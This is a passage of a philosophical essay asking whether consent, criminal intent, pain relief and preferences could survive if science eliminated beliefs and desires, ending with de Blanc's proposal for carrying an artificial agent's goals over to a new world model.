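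Promising depends less on beliefs and desires, because Anna's friend can hold her to her promise to pay him back on Friday whatever was going on in her head. Similarly, courts often enforce contracts based on what people said and signed. Without intentions, there would be no difference between a sincere promise and an insincere one, but people might still make promises and keep or break them.

The relief of pain seems to be the value least threatened by the loss of beliefs and desires, provided that pain itself is real. On Lewis's full theory it might not be, because either all his mental terms refer to something or none do. But suppose that neuroscientists found pains and no beliefs or desires. A nurse could no longer say that her patient wanted the pain to stop, though she could still see him wince and give him morphine. Some philosophers hold that pain is bad only because the sufferer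 wants it to stop. If they are right, the value of relieving pain depends on desire, much as welfare does, and is less secure than it seems.

Even dropping the word "pain" need not change the nurse's work. In a passage that Tümkaya quotes, Rorty says that people could stop talking about sensations with no worse consequence than "an inconvenient linguistic reform", though he thinks only a fanatic would bother. He meant that the brain processes would still be there under another name. This would reassure the nurse only if those processes included whatever makes pain worth relieving.

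### Anna agrees to an operation

Suppose Anna has gallstones and a surgeon offers to remove her gallbladder. He explains the risks, and she signs a form. By the usual standard, she has consented if she understands what he will do and is willing to have it done, and if nobody has forced or misled her. None of the philosophers discussed so far works through such a case, but we can work out what their views imply about it.

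If theory-theory is correct and science radically changes our understanding of the mind, Anna might live in the world where hundreds of separate systems produce people's behaviour. In that world, one system answers the surgeon's questions and another moves the pen. No state in her is about the operation and also causes her signature. On Lewis's definition, she has no beliefs about the operation and no desire to have it, so she hasn't consented in the usual sense, and neither has anyone else.

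But people in that world behave as people do in a world with beliefs. If the surgeon had told Anna that one patient in three dies, she would have refused. Her signature depends on what he told her, however many causal routes connect the two. Surgeons could adopt a new standard and operate only when they have given the patient accurate information and her agreement depends on it. That standard would still distinguish Anna from a patient who signed because someone told him the form was a receipt.

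The new standard would not replace everything. Suppose Anna's sister had been pressing her for weeks to have the operation, and either the pressure or the surgeon's explanation would have been enough to get Anna to sign. People would want to know whether she agreed because she thought the operation would help or because she wanted her sister to leave her alone. If there were no beliefs or desires, neither answer would be true. Surgeons could protect patients from pressure by keeping relatives out of the room, but they could not say that one patient had signed for her own reasons and another had not.

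Scientists might find something closer to such reasons, for example a state in Anna that carried the surgeon's information and combined with others to produce her signature. They might also be able to tell whether the signature came from that state or from the sister's pressure. Surgeons could then keep nearly all of what they meant by consent. But on Lewis's definition such a state would probably count as a belief, because it would nearly fit the platitudes. Discovering it would therefore also be a good reason to deny that beliefs had been eliminated.

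The problem is easier if theory-theory is correct and science only revises the idea of belief. Suppose the surgeon tells Anna that one patient in a hundred has a serious complication. She repeats the figure when he asks, but another part of her mind stores the assumption that nothing will go wrong, and this assumption does more to make her sign. She still has beliefs and has still agreed to something. But the surgeon needs to know how much of her mind has taken in the risk, and her ability to repeat the figure is a poor test of that. Consent would depend on a successor to belief that comes in degrees, and hospitals would have to decide what degree is enough.

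According to simulation theory, the surgeon might find out whether Anna is willing by imagining himself in her place. The theory describes how he finds out, so by itself it doesn't change the standard, and his imagined willingness is not her consent. Simulation theory matters more when she is unconscious and a friend has to say what she would have wanted. Students in Loewenstein and Adler's study misjudged the price they themselves would want for a mug once they owned it, so a friend who imagines Anna's situation may well misjudge what she would choose.

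Ramsey imagines a case in which people's simulations succeed but the states they share are not really beliefs and desires. Whether consent could be defined in terms of those states instead would depend on what was wrong with them. If the only problem was that they didn't last as long as people expect beliefs to, a surgeon could presumably accept them as a kind of understanding. If they were not about anything, nothing in Anna would be about the risks of the operation. The surgeon might predict perfectly that she would sign and never complain, but if he cared about being understood, he would have lost that.

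On the narrative practice hypothesis, we would look at the conversation between Anna and her surgeon. He asks why she wants the operation, and she says that the attacks are ruining her sleep and she thinks the operation will end them. He can ask more, and she can change her mind. Hospitals could continue this practice even if neuroscientists cast doubt on whether beliefs exist. It gives patients time and a chance to refuse, and it makes the surgeon answerable for what he says. Those benefits don't obviously depend on whether anything in Anna corresponds to the word "thinks".

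But her explanation is still a factual claim, and if there are no beliefs, every such explanation is false. So the practice of consent would continue with its factual claims in doubt, and people would have to decide whether its other benefits made it worth keeping.

Hutto's view also raises a problem for consent that doesn't depend on eliminativism. He thinks people do most routine things without propositional attitudes. Signing a form may be routine for a patient who is on his eighth of the morning. If so, he has signed just as Anna did, but he may not have thought about what his signature permits.

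### Churchland on rebuilding the norms

Churchland denied that eliminative materialism would end people's "normative concerns". He thought people would rebuild them using the deeper understanding that a mature neuroscience would supply. Scientists would first describe the different ways a brain can work, and people would then decide which of these to value and encourage, for example because they were more efficient or reliable.

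He was writing about norms of good thinking, not ethics or law. It is fairly easy to see how his proposal might work for thinking. If a brain can learn from experience without storing anything like sentences, people could value quick, accurate learning without mentioning beliefs. Consent is harder to treat this way, because a surgeon who asks for it is not trying to make Anna's brain work better. She may refuse an operation that would do her good, and the surgeon is supposed to respect her refusal.

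The strangest future in Churchland's paper makes the difficulty clearer. A cable of some 200 million nerve fibres joins the two halves of the brain. Even if each fibre could be in only one of two states each second, the cable would carry 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. Churchland imagines scientists implanting devices that connect separate brains in a similar way. Hockey teams and ballet companies would coordinate as closely as the two halves of one brain, spoken language might disappear, and libraries would hold recordings of neural activity. People would understand one another "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally".

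Churchland doesn't ask how people in this future would give or refuse consent. If Anna and her surgeon were connected in this way, their plans would directly affect each other's brains without either person's permission, much as the two halves of one brain affect each other. It might be impossible to tell whether Anna had agreed or the surgeon's brain had overridden hers, and people who cared about the difference would have a reason not to have the device implanted.

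In later work, Churchland (1998) expected ideas about moral knowledge and ideas about the brain to improve one another, but denied that this would involve deducing values from facts. He drew a parallel with the philosophy of science, which also benefits from research into how brains represent and learn things. According to Tümkaya, Patricia Churchland likewise denies that people can deduce what ought to be from what is.

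Ward finds two parts in Paul Churchland's view of ethics. One explains how people acquire their ethical beliefs, and the other is supposed to explain why some values are better than others. The distinction matters for consent. Neuroscientists might find that Anna's signature depended on what the surgeon told her, and might explain how he learned to care whether it did, but the surgeon would still need a reason to think that he *should* care.

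A further problem resembles the charge that eliminativists refute themselves. To value something seems to be partly to want it, or to believe that it is good. If nobody has beliefs or desires, it is unclear what people would be doing when they decided which brain states to value. Churchland would presumably answer, as he did with vital spirit, that this objection assumes the old theory of valuing, and that a new theory would have its own account. But he gives no such account, so for now the claim that people could rebuild their norms is only a hope.

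He also allowed that even if neuroscientists showed that there are no beliefs, the discovery might have no noticeable effect on common practice, because "old ways die hard". Surgeons might go on asking for consent for centuries, but a surgeon who accepted the discovery would have to say "I need to know that you understand" while thinking it literally false.

### Whether people could do without it

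Baker drew the opposite lesson from the difficulty of doing without beliefs. According to its publisher's description, Baker's *Saving Belief* (1987) argues that nobody can reduce ideas such as belief to ideas that don't involve content, but that people need them in order to know things. On her view, these ideas therefore need no foundation in physical science. If she is right, a surgeon can rely on Anna's understanding even if nobody has found it in her brain.

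Lycan lists indispensability among arguments against eliminativism, and mentions that people may need beliefs for activities less intellectual than prediction and reasoning. He thinks the indispensability argument could become a powerful defence of folk psychology, but his own case doesn't rely on it.

His caution seems wise. People may be unable to do without an idea even if nothing real corresponds to it. Sailors in a lifeboat, for example, may be unable to keep rowing unless they think a ship is near, even if there is no ship. Similarly, the catastrophe Fodor describes wouldn't show that there are beliefs. It would be a reason to hope that there are, and perhaps to demand very good evidence before acting as if there were none.

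### Criminal intent

Criminal courts depend on mental states at least as much as hospitals do. In California, burning down a house on purpose is arson, punishable by up to eight years in prison, while causing the same fire recklessly is a lesser crime that may lead only to a fine. Recklessness means knowing about a risk and ignoring it, so even the lesser crime depends on the person's state of mind.

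Malle and Nelson (2003) think that nobody today would consider a legal system just if it ignored offenders' mental states. They are probably right, which shows how much would have to change if there were no intentions. No one would ever have committed arson as California defines it. The state could instead punish everyone who causes a fire, or lock up whoever seems likely to cause another. Either system would distinguish much less than current law does between a man who knocked over a candle and a man who poured petrol through a letterbox.

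Morse (2013), in *Responsibility and Mental Capacity*, calls criminal law a "thoroughly folk-psychological enterprise". He argues that it is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything people do. Determinism is a separate challenge from elimination, though the two are easy to confuse. Moore distinguishes determinism from the claim that people are merely machines, and the title of Morse's *Determinism and the Death of Folk Psychology* (2008) names both challenges. If the man with the petrol intended to burn the house, he intended it even if his childhood caused the intention and even if the intention was a state of his brain. Only elimination would mean that he had no intention.

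Morse answers elimination by putting the burden of proof on its supporters. He argues in *Neuroscience, Free Will, and Criminal Responsibility* (2015) that courts are justified in using folk psychology until science conclusively shows that reasons can't guide people and that mental states play no part in explaining behaviour. Neither Churchland nor Ramsey and colleagues claimed to have shown that.

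But a defence lawyer could turn the burden of proof around. The prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that her client meant to start the fire, so if it is reasonable to doubt that anyone ever means to do anything, no court should convict him. *Does Criminal Responsibility Rest Upon a False Supposition?* also appeals to reasonable doubt, but it casts doubt on the case against psychology's role in law.

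Morse could answer that courts have never treated such general doubts as reasonable. A juror who wondered whether the house was an illusion would not have to acquit. This answer is fair while eliminativism remains speculative, but it would weaken if good evidence for eliminativism accumulated. A doubt based on neuroscience would then be more like a doubt about whether a fingerprint test is reliable than a doubt about whether houses exist. A court might have to ask, well before the science was conclusive, whether it could still send people to prison for their intentions.

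In an interview with Richard Marshall, *responsibility and punishment*, the philosopher of law Katrina Sifferd says that if Churchland is right, jurors who try to work out whether a defendant intended to kill are looking for something that doesn't exist, and no one can justify their verdicts. She doesn't think he is right. In her view, everyday ideas are usually roughly accurate. People wrongly thought that solids have no gaps inside them, but they still correctly distinguished solids from liquids and gases, and could predict that a stone would behave differently from water. She expects the distinction between belief and desire to prove similarly accurate.

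Sifferd's comparison supports revising the concept of belief rather than eliminating it, though this depends on which everyday concepts we compare it with. We kept the concept of a solid but gave up the concept of a demon. Sifferd relies mainly on the argument from success to group beliefs with solids, and simulation theory weakens that argument.

She has a stronger point about what would replace folk psychology in court. A brain scan means nothing to jurors until someone explains it in everyday terms, for instance by saying that a dark spot is a tumour that probably left the defendant unable to control his impulses. Even then they may draw the wrong lesson, because the scan does not settle whether an abnormal brain is a reason for mercy or for fear. In one case, the defence hoped to get a lighter sentence by presenting evidence that the defendant's brain showed signs of psychopathy. The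 jurors seem to have thought it made him more to blame, and they sentenced him to death.

Sifferd thinks that the best way to protect responsibility is to show that mental states are brain states, just as light is electromagnetic radiation. An intention could then cause someone to start a fire in the same way that anything else in the brain causes movement. She criticises Morse for relying on the philosopher John Searle, who holds that consciousness depends on the brain but is not simply brain activity. If a conscious intention does all its causal work through the brain states beneath it, she argues, anything more to the intention than those brain states has no effect. A court that cared about the conscious part would then be looking for something that played no role in causing the act.

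Her own work with William Hirstein suggests what the law might base responsibility on if it could no longer appeal to belief and desire. Sifferd and Hirstein argue that legal responsibility depends on a person's executive functions, the abilities that let someone plan, hold back an impulse and adjust to rules. They distinguish impulsive psychopaths, who they think may be less responsible, from those who control themselves well enough to stay out of prison. They do not propose executive function as a substitute for intention. But scientists might be able to describe and test self-control even if they found no separate beliefs. A court could then ask whether a defendant had been able to stop himself, though not whether he had meant to burn the house or only to frighten the people inside.

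### Preferences without desires

Some people state values in terms of preferences. An economist may say that a policy makes people better off if it gives them more of what they prefer. Whether elimination would threaten such claims depends on what a preference is.

Decision theorists describe a person's choices with probabilities for what might happen and utilities for how good each outcome would be. Suppose a health economist asks Anna to choose between living with gallstones and an operation that either cures her or kills her. We can give being cured a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0. If she would take the operation when the chance of a cure is above 0.95 and refuse it when the chance is below that, then living with gallstones has a utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

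On a mental reading, 0.95 measures how much Anna wants to keep living with gallstones compared with the other two outcomes, while on a behavioural reading it only summarises which choices she would make. Thoma writes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers who write about decision theory favour the mental reading. They think the theory should explain choices as folk psychology does, and that it can only do this if preferences are mental states. She argues that even people who want such explanations should side with the economists and treat preferences as behavioural.

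Thoma's conclusion would be useful to an eliminativist, though she is not defending eliminativism. In the world where hundreds of systems produce behaviour, Anna still chooses the operation at some odds and refuses it at others. She therefore has preferences on the behavioural reading, and a hospital can try to satisfy them. A third reading treats a preference as a disposition to choose, which different mechanisms may produce in different people. Preferences of that kind would also exist in the world of many systems.

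This protection has a drawback, because choices matter to people partly because of the beliefs and desires that explain them. Suppose Anna reaches for a glass of clear cleaning fluid when there is a glass of water beside it. On the simplest behavioural reading, she prefers the cleaning fluid. Most people would say that she wanted water and thought the glass contained it, so a friend who knocks it out of her hand does her a favour. An economist who can't mention her beliefs could say instead that she would have chosen the other glass if the glasses had been labelled. This gives the right answer, but the economist then has to say which of her hypothetical choices count. Some labels would inform her and others would only frighten her, and people normally tell these apart by asking whether they give her true beliefs.

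The mug experiment raises another problem, because the students' choices implied one price before they owned the mug and another after. If preferences are only patterns of choice, there may be no answer to which price reflects the mug's value to them. Appealing to mental states might not settle this either, since owning a mug might really change how much someone wants it.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

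Peter de Blanc described a similar problem for machines in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An artificial agent's goal may be defined in terms of the things in its model of the world, and if a better model replaces the old one, the goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc suggests carrying the old values over with a mapping between the states of the two models, chosen to make them behave as similarly as possible. For instance, a new state gets the value 0.7 if it corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1 and with probability 0.3 to one worth 0. He tried this only on very simple models, and a good match in behaviour doesn't guarantee that the new state has what made the old one worth pursuing. A method that always takes the best available match could also find a successor for anything, including demons, whereas Lewis's definition at least allows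 that nothing comes close enough. Surgeons in a world without beliefs could use such a mapping to find the brain states that most resemble understanding, but they would still have to decide whether those states were enough to make an operation permissible.
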